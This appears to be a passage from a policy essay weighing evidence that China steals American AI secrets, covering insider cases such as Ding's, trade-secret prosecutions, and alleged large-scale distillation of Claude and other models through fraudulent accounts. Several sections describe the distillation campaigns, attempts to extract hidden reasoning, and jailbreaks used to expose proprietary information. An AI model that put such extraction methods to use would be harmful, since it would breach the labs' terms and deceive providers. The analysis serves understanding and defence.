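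That October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's affiliates. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft. It does not require a link to a government, so the sanctions do not revive the espionage case. They also fit awkwardly with the trial, where prosecutors presented MiraclePlus as one of the organisations Ding deceived. China strongly objected to the sanctions (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

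### Thefts in other industries

Some Chinese theft is certainly state-directed. The clearest case involves Yanjun Xu, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Xu invited Western aviation experts to China to give paid talks, then asked them for information beyond what the talks covered. In 2017 he approached an engineer at GE Aviation, which had developed a valuable way of making engine fan blades from composite materials. The FBI found out and persuaded the engineer to pretend to cooperate with Xu. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to meet the engineer, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

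Other cases had a commercial motive. In 2011 Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, recruited an engineer from its American supplier, AMSC, to steal the software that controlled its turbines. Sinovel then used the software without paying, and AMSC lost most of its market value. A jury convicted Sinovel of theft in 2018. That year the FBI also arrested Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer who had taken plans from the company's self-driving car project before leaving to join a Chinese carmaker. He pleaded guilty, but prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement.

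| Case | Insider or hacker | State role | Time to detection | Use made of the material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, AI supercomputers | Insider | Not proved; judge acquitted him of espionage | 19 months | Helped him pitch to investors, prosecutors said |
| Xu, aircraft engines | Intelligence officer recruiting insiders | Proved | Under a year for the GE approach | None known; the FBI controlled what he received |
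| Fujian Jinhua, memory chips | Insiders who changed employer | State-owned company charged, then acquitted | About a year | Engineers at its Taiwanese partner had access to it |
| Sinovel, wind turbines | Recruited insider | None charged | About three months | Ran in working turbines |
| Zhang, self-driving cars | Insider | None charged | Weeks | None shown |
| Pangang, white pigment | Consultant working with former employees | Proved against the consultant; charges against the state-owned company dropped | More than ten years | Went into the design of a factory |

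The Xu and Sinovel cases show that a thief's connection to the state is a poor guide to how much damage the theft does. Xu had government backing but obtained little. Sinovel, which wanted to save money, was running the stolen code in its turbines within months.

The table contains no hackers, partly because hackers can work from China, where American police cannot arrest them. In October 2018 prosecutors charged two other officers from Xu's branch of the ministry with directing a hacking campaign against aerospace companies. The charges were detailed, but a court can't test them unless the defendants appear.

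### Acquittals and abandoned cases

The governments and companies behind a theft are harder to convict than the people who carry it out. Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker, faced charges over trade secrets stolen from the American company Micron. Its Taiwanese partner, UMC, pleaded guilty in 2020, but a judge acquitted Jinhua of economic espionage after a trial without a jury (Daily Journal).

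The pigment case lasted even longer. In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, a California consultant, of economic espionage for selling DuPont's method of making the pigment titanium dioxide to state-owned Chinese companies. Prosecutors didn't bring one of the buyers, Pangang, to trial until 2026, and they dropped the case within days, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. The Justice Department cannot bring the charges again (Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*). The theft and the buyer's identity are documented, but no court has found Pangang guilty.

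The indictment of Jinhua was part of the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to pursue Chinese economic espionage. Under the initiative, the department also prosecuted academics of Chinese origin, and most of those cases failed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was tried for allegedly hiding his links to a Chinese university from NASA, which funded some of his work. LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) reproduces the judge's order acquitting him on every charge. Prosecutors dropped a similar case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, and the Biden administration ended the initiative the next month.

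The academics' cases are weak evidence for or against claims of theft. Prosecutors mostly accused the professors of failing to disclose foreign ties, not of stealing anything, so adding these cases to a total of Chinese spies would count people who were never accused of spying. But the collapse of these cases does not cast doubt on the evidence against Xu or Sinovel.

### The missing cases

Someone who wants to know whether and how China steals from AI labs might use past trade-secret cases as a reference class, which is a group of past cases used to estimate how likely something is in a new case. An insurer estimating a house's flood risk can count both the similar houses nearby that flooded and those that stayed dry, but court records contain only thefts that someone noticed and a prosecutor decided to pursue.

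The first of these filters makes court records undercount the most skilled thieves. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage, told The Wire China that he had seen Ding's kind of behaviour before, "but not quite as blatantly". If careless employees and trained spies each committed 100 thefts, and the authorities caught half of the employees but only one in fifty of the spies, the courts would see 50 employees and two spies. Anyone relying on court records would conclude that spies committed about 4 per cent of the thefts, when they had committed half.

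Prosecutors' choice of which cases to charge can make China's share of thefts look larger than it is. Suppose engineers steal secrets 100 times for American rivals and 20 times for Chinese companies, and prosecutors charge one in fifty of the first group and half of the second. Court records will then contain two American cases and ten Chinese ones. Prosecutors have good reasons to favour cases that affect national security, but doing so distorts the count. At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved (Law360's *USA v. Ding*).

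Employers have also accused engineers of stealing secrets for American rivals. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying secrets about its Grok model before he was due to join OpenAI. These are only allegations, and xAI and OpenAI were already bitter opponents. In an older, better-established case, Anthony Levandowski took files from Google's self-driving car project and later became an executive at Uber. He pleaded guilty and received an 18-month sentence (the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*), but President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

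Levandowski's sentence was longer than Ding's, although officials had presented Ding's theft as a threat to national security. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from an American company, including files on technology for detecting missile launches, received a 46-month sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Ding's sentence does not suggest that the court considered his theft disastrous, though sentences depend on many things besides the value of the secrets.

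### How big the iceberg is

Estimating the total number of thefts in Aschenbrenner's iceberg requires knowing what share prosecutors bring to court. One case implies about 10 thefts if they prosecute one in ten, and about 100 if they prosecute one in a hundred. Nobody knows the share for AI labs, so we can infer very little about the total from the single case.

Even with a known prosecution rate, one case is compatible with a wide range of total thefts. If prosecutors bring one theft in ten to court, the chance of seeing exactly one case is about 24 per cent after three thefts, 39 per cent after ten and 14 per cent after thirty.

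How long Ding went unnoticed is the best evidence that the detection rate is low. He was not especially careful, yet a well-resourced company needed an outside tip to find most of what he had taken. This suggests that other employees have taken files without anyone noticing. But Ding was caught partly because he had to promote himself to investors. Engineers who quietly use old notes in a new job don't need to attract investors, and they may be much more common than spies.

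Even if many thefts have gone unprosecuted, most of them could therefore be of a kind that doesn't support the Harrises' argument. A hundred engineers like Ding would be a serious problem for the labs, and some of what they took would probably reach Chinese companies. But that would not show that Chinese intelligence had recruited any of them, or that anyone had copied a model's weights.

### Nationality and insider risk

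Ding is a Chinese national, and the Harrises saw the number of Chinese nationals at American labs as a risk. Pressure on relatives at home may make a Chinese citizen more vulnerable than a Canadian colleague. But this is a reason to be concerned for the welfare of such employees as well as for security, and it is weak evidence about any one person.

If a lab employs 400 Chinese nationals and two of them pass secrets to Beijing, anyone who suspects all 400 is wrong about 398 of them, or 99.5 per cent. A lab that suspected only Chinese nationals would also miss thieves of other nationalities. The engineer who stole for Sinovel was Serbian, and Liew's helpers included an American who had spent decades at DuPont. But the GE engineer who helped the FBI catch Xu was born in China.

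People who think nationality matters more than this often cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". When the law passed, Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese security policy, warned that it gave people a positive duty to help with spying. On the strongest version of this reading, Beijing can call on any Chinese citizen abroad to act as an agent at any time.

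Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, thinks people read too much into Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which is vague. The duty to assist intelligence work has legal limits, including Article 8's requirement that the intelligence services respect people's rights. Article 7 also doesn't specify when an engineer in California would have to steal from an employer. These limits may not restrain the security services much in practice. But if officials can pressure a family whatever the law says, they could do so before 2017, and Article 7 adds little to their power. Evidence that they have used such pressure on lab employees would be far more useful than further analysis of the law's wording.

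The trial evidence in Ding's case points to ambition rather than threats. He spent nearly two years looking for a job in China before he took anything. Measures such as limits on who can read sensitive files and closer checks on uploads would have stopped him, and they would work on employees of any nationality. They would also protect a researcher under pressure, who could truthfully tell an official about having no access to the files.

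Suspicion of Chinese scientists also does harm. Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey in 2023 of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, in which 42 per cent said they were afraid to do research and 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country. A group that campaigns for Asian American scholars helped to run the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to answer it, so the true shares could be lower. But if Graylin is right that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated in China, losing even a small share of them would hurt American labs.

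Suspicion that drives scientists out of the United States could also help China more than a theft would. In 2023 one of Ding's employees compared their hardships to those of Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who trained and worked in the United States. American officials suspected Qian of being a communist, took away his security clearance and held him under partial house arrest. He left in 1955 for China, where he helped build the country's first ballistic missiles and its first satellite.

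## Whether copying a model through its public interface counts as theft

Ding copied files that Google had tried to keep secret, whereas Chinese companies that distil an American model train their own on answers that the labs also sell to other customers. Distillation is the best documented way Chinese companies have acquired American AI capability, but Aschenbrenner and the Harrises mainly warned about the theft of weights and unpublished methods.

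### The allegations

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but it published none of that evidence. That April, the House Select Committee on China called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee relied partly on what OpenAI had told it, so its report was not independent confirmation.

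OpenAI wrote to the committee again in February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation, that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. It attributed about 150,000, less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, which had caused the most alarm in Washington.

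Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions. It had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax mid-campaign, and MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The largest campaign came later. Anthropic told two senators in a June letter, reported by Euronext, that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. By comparison, a case Google disclosed involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

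Outsiders cannot check the labs' records, but Chinese researchers have described the practice themselves. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, cites an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples. Researchers who publish such methods under their own names evidently don't consider them theft. These accounts show that Chinese developers distil American models, but the evidence for the scale of the campaigns comes only from the labs' own claims.

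### What the American agencies alleged

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies listed which models the companies had queried and which skills they wanted. The lists are specific, but they give conclusions without account records or any explanation of how the agencies linked the traffic to each company. Anthropic had at least outlined how it made that link.

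Some details in the lists are also odd. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later updates of the DeepSeek models, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the campaign's stated end in mid-2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone train on its answers. These problems are a reason not to rely on the details, though they do not show that the campaigns never happened.

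The agencies' boldest claim was that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens of answers from American models would have been less than 0.1 per cent of that. A small amount of good data can still matter a great deal late in training, so scale alone does not show whether the claim is right.

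The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said in the same technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research.

The phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is weaker than it may sound. On the American intelligence agencies' standard scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, though the advisory may not use that scale. By September, Beijing certainly knew about the allegations. AsiaOne reports that American officials had raised them with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. It matters more whether the government knew about the campaigns as they began and whether it encouraged them.

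The documents that Reuters reviewed show that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but they contain no instruction to distil American models. It is reasonable to infer that the government knew about these particular campaigns, but a claim that it directed them would be unsupported, and the agencies did not make that claim.

They accused the companies of violating the labs' terms of use. Neither their summary nor their accounts of the companies alleged that anyone had stolen weights or source code. The closest thing to a secret in these accounts is the hidden reasoning a model does before it answers, which some of the companies tried to extract.

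### How China and the companies replied

The Chinese embassy called the White House's first formal complaint, in April 2026, "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and openness, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

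The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that American firms had distilled many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. It did not address the fraudulent accounts. But a US official told Reuters that Chinese officials at the Chengdu meetings had privately said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, though they made no firm commitments.

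None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek had responded to the earlier accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. It told the journal's reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though the web pages it used might have contained some of those models' answers. Its denial of deliberate distillation conflicts with what OpenAI and the agencies say.

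In July 2026 American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale for its new model, Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). This is a good argument against the view that K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5. But if MiniMax could switch to a new Claude model within a day, Moonshot could have collected answers from Fable 5 and used them in the last stage of training.

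### How much distillation adds to a model

Published experiments suggest that distillation copies narrow skills well but a model's full range of abilities poorly. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the new models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. More careful tests showed that the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the training answers did not cover.

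DeepSeek's R1 paper reports a much better result for reasoning. Its researchers tried two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights). Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems, brought it to 47 per cent on a hard mathematics competition. Training it on 800,000 examples, including R1's worked answers, brought it to about 73 per cent. The paper concludes that distillation was cheap and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

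Those 800,000 examples are a rough yardstick for Anthropic's figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | about a fifth |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | about 4 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | about 16 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 36 times |

An exchange is not always a usable training example, and a large model may need more examples than a small one. Still, MiniMax and Alibaba collected enough exchanges to make a real difference to particular skills such as coding. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek look too few to explain much of its progress, although DeepSeek may have collected more from OpenAI.

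Nobody outside the Chinese companies has measured how much their main models gained from distillation. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason for the narrow gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

### Whether the law would call it theft

The simplest complaint is breach of contract. AsiaOne notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to develop competing ones. Anthropic also does not sell Claude in China, so customers there who used fraudulent accounts obtained a service the company had refused them. That is deceptive and may be unlawful, but breaking a contract is not usually theft.

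Copyright offers the labs little help. Shen cites experts who pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted, and American law does require a human author for copyright. But this addresses only copyright claims, not other kinds of legal claims.

Trade-secret law is more promising for the labs. American law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because rivals do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A rival may work out the secret by studying a product it has bought, but may not obtain it by "improper means", which include misrepresentation. The labs can argue that opening accounts under false names is misrepresentation, though the companies accused of copying can reply that an answer a lab sells to any customer is not a secret.

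In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an American appeals court held that a company might have misappropriated a rival's database of life-insurance quotes even though each quote was public. Anyone could request a quote from a website, but the company had used a program to collect millions of them. A lab could make the same argument about millions of its model's answers, though it would have to show what secret they revealed together. The lab would have a stronger case over the model's hidden reasoning, which it does not sell.

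The labs' own conduct complicates their moral case. Jeffrey Ding raised Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which followed a June 2025 ruling that training a model on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. By the same reasoning, the labs have a better complaint about how Chinese companies obtained their models' answers than about training on them. The commerce ministry's charge of double standards also has a weakness, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no such general permission for closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

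### How extraction became espionage

The accusers did not all use the word theft. Anthropic wrote that the companies had "illicitly" extracted Claude's capabilities and violated its terms of service. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation that they had "violated corporate law". OpenAI complained about free-riding, but FDD titled its policy brief on the complaint *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

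The White House's April memo described the use of proxy accounts, and of jailbreaks to "expose proprietary information". The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) recast this as foreigners "cracking into" American networks. Shen reports that by July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written of "stealing proprietary US technology" and a State Department official had called Moonshot's alleged distillation a "heist".

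Press coverage also shifted the accusation from companies to China. The September advisory concerned six companies and their development strategies, but CyberScoop reported that distillation was a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy". The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) accuses the country itself, though the article names the companies. Someone who read only these accounts could reasonably think the agencies had confirmed Aschenbrenner's 2024 warning.

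Even if a court ruled that MiniMax stole from Anthropic by distilling Claude, the ruling would not be evidence that anyone had copied Claude's weights or read Anthropic's unpublished research. Citing distillation as proof of those thefts merges distinct dangers, which is the second of the six tests for threat inflation.

### Whether it shows the same intent

People who see a single Chinese campaign reasonably reply that companies willing to lie to get a model's answers would also accept its weights, and that the purpose is the same in both cases. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that R1 was the product of a distillation "attack", and his institute treats distillation as part of a wider campaign of theft and sabotage. FDD describes distillation as a way around American chip controls.

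Demand for American capability comes from the Chinese state as well as from companies. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that researchers at military institutions had used the answers of American models to train their own specialised systems.

This is good evidence of motive. It weakens Lohn's suggestion that China had only limited reasons to steal AI until recently, since DeepSeek was allegedly distilling American models by late 2024. But it is much weaker evidence of break-ins. A government would tolerate distillation whether or not it was also hacking the labs, because distillation is cheap and hard to punish.

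Distillation is some evidence against the most alarming warnings. A company that had Claude's weights could run its own copy and read the hidden reasoning directly. Moonshot tried to reconstruct that reasoning through the public interface, and MiniMax had to wait for each new model to go on sale. If the Harrises were right that Beijing had passed the labs' secrets to China's leading AI companies, it is odd that those companies still depended on customer accounts.

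This argument has limits. An intelligence service might keep stolen weights to itself, and a Chinese company that had the weights but was short of chips might still prefer to buy answers, because the American lab then does the computing. But a chip shortage explains buying ordinary answers better than it explains reconstructing hidden reasoning, which a company with the weights would not have to do.

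### Why stronger vaults would not stop it

The kind of security RAND recommends protects a model's weights, but distillation doesn't require taking them. Osmonbekov (2026) makes this point about Alibaba, which, according to Anthropic, narrowed the gap without stealing servers or smuggling chips. She adds that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation.

Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, or about eight kilobytes, Alibaba would have received roughly 60 kilobytes of text a second. Limiting outgoing data to one megabyte a second would greatly delay a theft of weights, but it would not have slowed this campaign. Isolated networks and staff background checks would not have helped either, since no employee had to do anything wrong.

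The defences that might work are changes to the product itself. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advised labs to give subtly altered answers to users suspected of distillation.

The Next Web objects that honest customers would then get worse answers without knowing it. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a lab's detector catches 95 per cent of distillers but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers. Unless its detector were much more accurate, the lab would mostly be giving worse answers to honest customers.

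There are early signs that safeguards against distillation matter. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective defences against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). No other source is cited for this, and Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month. But if the source is right, Z.AI relied on American models' answers enough that losing them helped delay GLM-5.5. It would also now have more reason to want an American model's weights, as Anthropic predicted in August, and security around those weights does matter against that danger.

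## What Chinese AI progress says about theft

Z.AI's delay suggests that distillation helps Chinese developers, but their models may stay close behind American ones for other reasons too. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that a failure to protect algorithmic secrets was "probably the most likely way" for China to stay competitive. China has stayed competitive, so either the secrets leaked or he underestimated what Chinese developers could do without them.

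### How far behind China is

By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 used about a sixth of the computing power that GPT-4 used in 2023, and it was clearly the better model. At the rate of progress Aschenbrenner himself gives, 21 months of better methods would have cut the computing power needed to match GPT-4 to less than a seventh. V3's efficiency was therefore roughly in line with the trend, which gives little reason to suspect theft.

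Epoch AI also combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. In January 2026 it reported that every model to set a new high score since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Most estimates from 2026 are similar. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier that spring. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as a Claude model from four months earlier.

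Testers disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares CAISI's results, which suggested that the gap was growing, with those of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which showed it holding steady. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute thought it was shrinking, from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven.

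The choice of tests explains some of this. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Mythos Preview 93 per cent on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80 per cent. A test on which every good model scores near the maximum cannot show much of a gap. That is a reason for caution about Stanford University's figure of 2.7 per cent for the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which The Next Web (2026) described as a collapse.

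Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was probably the most capable Chinese model at the time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). British and American testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

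Z.AI's September model seemed to match Mythos Preview at building exploits, so the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that people could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. But Mythos Preview was only five months old by then, and CAISI had already put GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking. In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) that the overall gap might grow to nine months.

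All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. American labs have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese developers may too. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called it "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Chinese developers don't.

### Keeping up with fewer chips

China's developers have kept this close with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use to compare computing power. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, and expects the Huawei site to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

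The shortage will probably last. AI chips need special fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Chinese developers also smuggle in Nvidia chips and rent computers abroad, so they have more computing power than Huawei's output alone provides. Even so, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

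Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on China in April that a mixture of efficient models, smuggling, computers abroad, distillation and other factors was probably making up for the chips China lacks. Stolen secrets could be one of those other factors, but he did not mention them.

### Five ways to stay close

Chinese developers could have learned to build their models in at least five ways, and each should leave some evidence that the others would not.

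| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Chinese labs publish useful methods before anyone else | Several cases, including DeepSeek's |
| Published research | Chinese labs quickly adopt methods that appear in papers, but are slow to match secret ones | Strong for published methods; outsiders can't measure the rest |
| Hiring | A Chinese lab improves soon after it recruits someone from an American one | No systematic record |
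| Distillation | Chinese models gain most in the skills their makers asked American models about, and progress slows when labs block access | Z.AI's delay, according to one unnamed person |
| Stolen secrets | A Chinese lab uses an unpublished American method with no research of its own leading up to it | No public case |

Several of these are probably true at once, and a Chinese developer could use a stolen idea in one part of a model and its own invention in another.

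American labs also keep secrets from one another, yet their best models perform similarly. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a leading model within a four-week period in late 2025, and Epoch AI scored them at 154, 150 and 152. Aschenbrenner had expected the labs to move further apart once they stopped publishing. They stayed close, and people do not usually attribute that to spying. The comparison with China is imperfect, because staff move between these companies more easily than between California and Beijing, and all three have plenty of chips. But it shows that a lab can stay near the frontier without stealing its rivals' files.

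Z.AI's progress in hacking is harder to explain. Its models apparently went from far below Anthropic's Mythos Preview in June to about level with it in September, at least at building exploits. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so Z.AI could not simply have opened accounts and copied its answers. Stolen weights could explain the jump, but so could Z.AI's own research or distillation of the strong American models that went on sale that summer. The jump is therefore a good reason to investigate whether a theft happened, but only weak evidence that one did.

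### Whether a steady lag points to distillation

AFPI argues that the best Chinese models have consistently been a few months behind since early 2025, and that repeated distillation explains this better than independent innovation does. Mahmood (2026) went further in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, telling the House committee that independent innovation would be "highly unlikely" to produce such a pattern.

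The lag has been less steady than this suggests. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's best model scored 145 in July 2025, about two points below xAI's Grok 4. By the end of the year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154, while the newest models from DeepSeek and Moonshot were still at about 145. The scores have margins of error of a few points, but the gap seems to have grown from about two points to nine during the period AFPI describes as steady.

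A steady lag would not need distillation anyway. Suppose that American and Chinese labs use equally good methods, but the Chinese labs always have a fixed fraction *f* of the computing power. Suppose too that effective computing power, meaning chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows by a factor of *g* every year. Then:

lag in years = log(1/*f*) / log(*g*)

If effective computing power grows twelvefold a year and Chinese labs have a quarter as much as American ones, they will be just under seven months behind. If they have a tenth as much, they will be about 11 months behind. The lag stays the same as long as that ratio and the growth rate do, whether the Chinese labs invented their methods, read about them or stole them.

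Researchers could look for a more specific sign of distillation. Chinese scores should jump a few weeks or months after each American release, especially in the skills the Chinese companies had asked the American model about. The jumps should also spread between Chinese companies because, as CNAS points out, once one company has absorbed an American model's skills, others can distil from it. AFPI compares only overall scores, which can't reveal this pattern.

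Mahmood conceded that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding China up. Chan told the same hearing that distillation could improve a model only to a limited extent and did not fully explain China's progress.

### DeepSeek's own inventions

Harris and Harris used DeepSeek's methods to show how valuable a small idea can be. They were right, but DeepSeek's own researchers had developed those methods and published them.

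In May 2024, a month before Aschenbrenner's essays came out, DeepSeek published a way of compressing the data that a model stores about the text it has already read. It reported that this cut the memory needed for that data by 93 per cent compared with its previous model. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek had published a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computing power, which it later used to train R1. The model answers the same problem several times, and training rewards the answers that do better than the group's average, which removes the need for a second large model to judge them.

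A third, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, came in 2025. An ordinary transformer compares every token with all the tokens before it, which takes about five billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 tokens. With sparse attention, the model first picks out the 2,000 most relevant earlier tokens for each one, so it needs only about 200 million full comparisons, plus a less demanding scan to choose them. Chan notes that Z.AI has adopted the method. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts seven Chinese developers with formidable models, and this sort of borrowing helps explain how there can be so many without Chinese intelligence giving secrets to each one.

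DeepSeek had an important part of a reasoning model before OpenAI showed that such models worked, which weakens Aschenbrenner's view that China would be stuck at the "data wall" unless it got the American breakthrough. DeepSeek still benefited from seeing o1 succeed, and someone may have told its researchers more than OpenAI made public. But its published work shows how it could have reached R1 without stolen secrets.

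This doesn't clear DeepSeek of theft, because a company can publish its own ideas while also using stolen ones, which it would be unlikely to write about. But the published methods do show that DeepSeek's researchers can make the kind of discovery the Harrises assumed China would want to steal.

### Scoring the forecasts

The period in which Aschenbrenner expected breakthroughs to leak ended in June 2026. AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published in April 2025, is more specific. It is a month-by-month story in which, in February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* uses RAND's security levels. In the story, OpenBrain has reached SL3 by 2026, which roughly matches or slightly exceeds the security levels in recent assessments of OpenAI and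 Anthropic.

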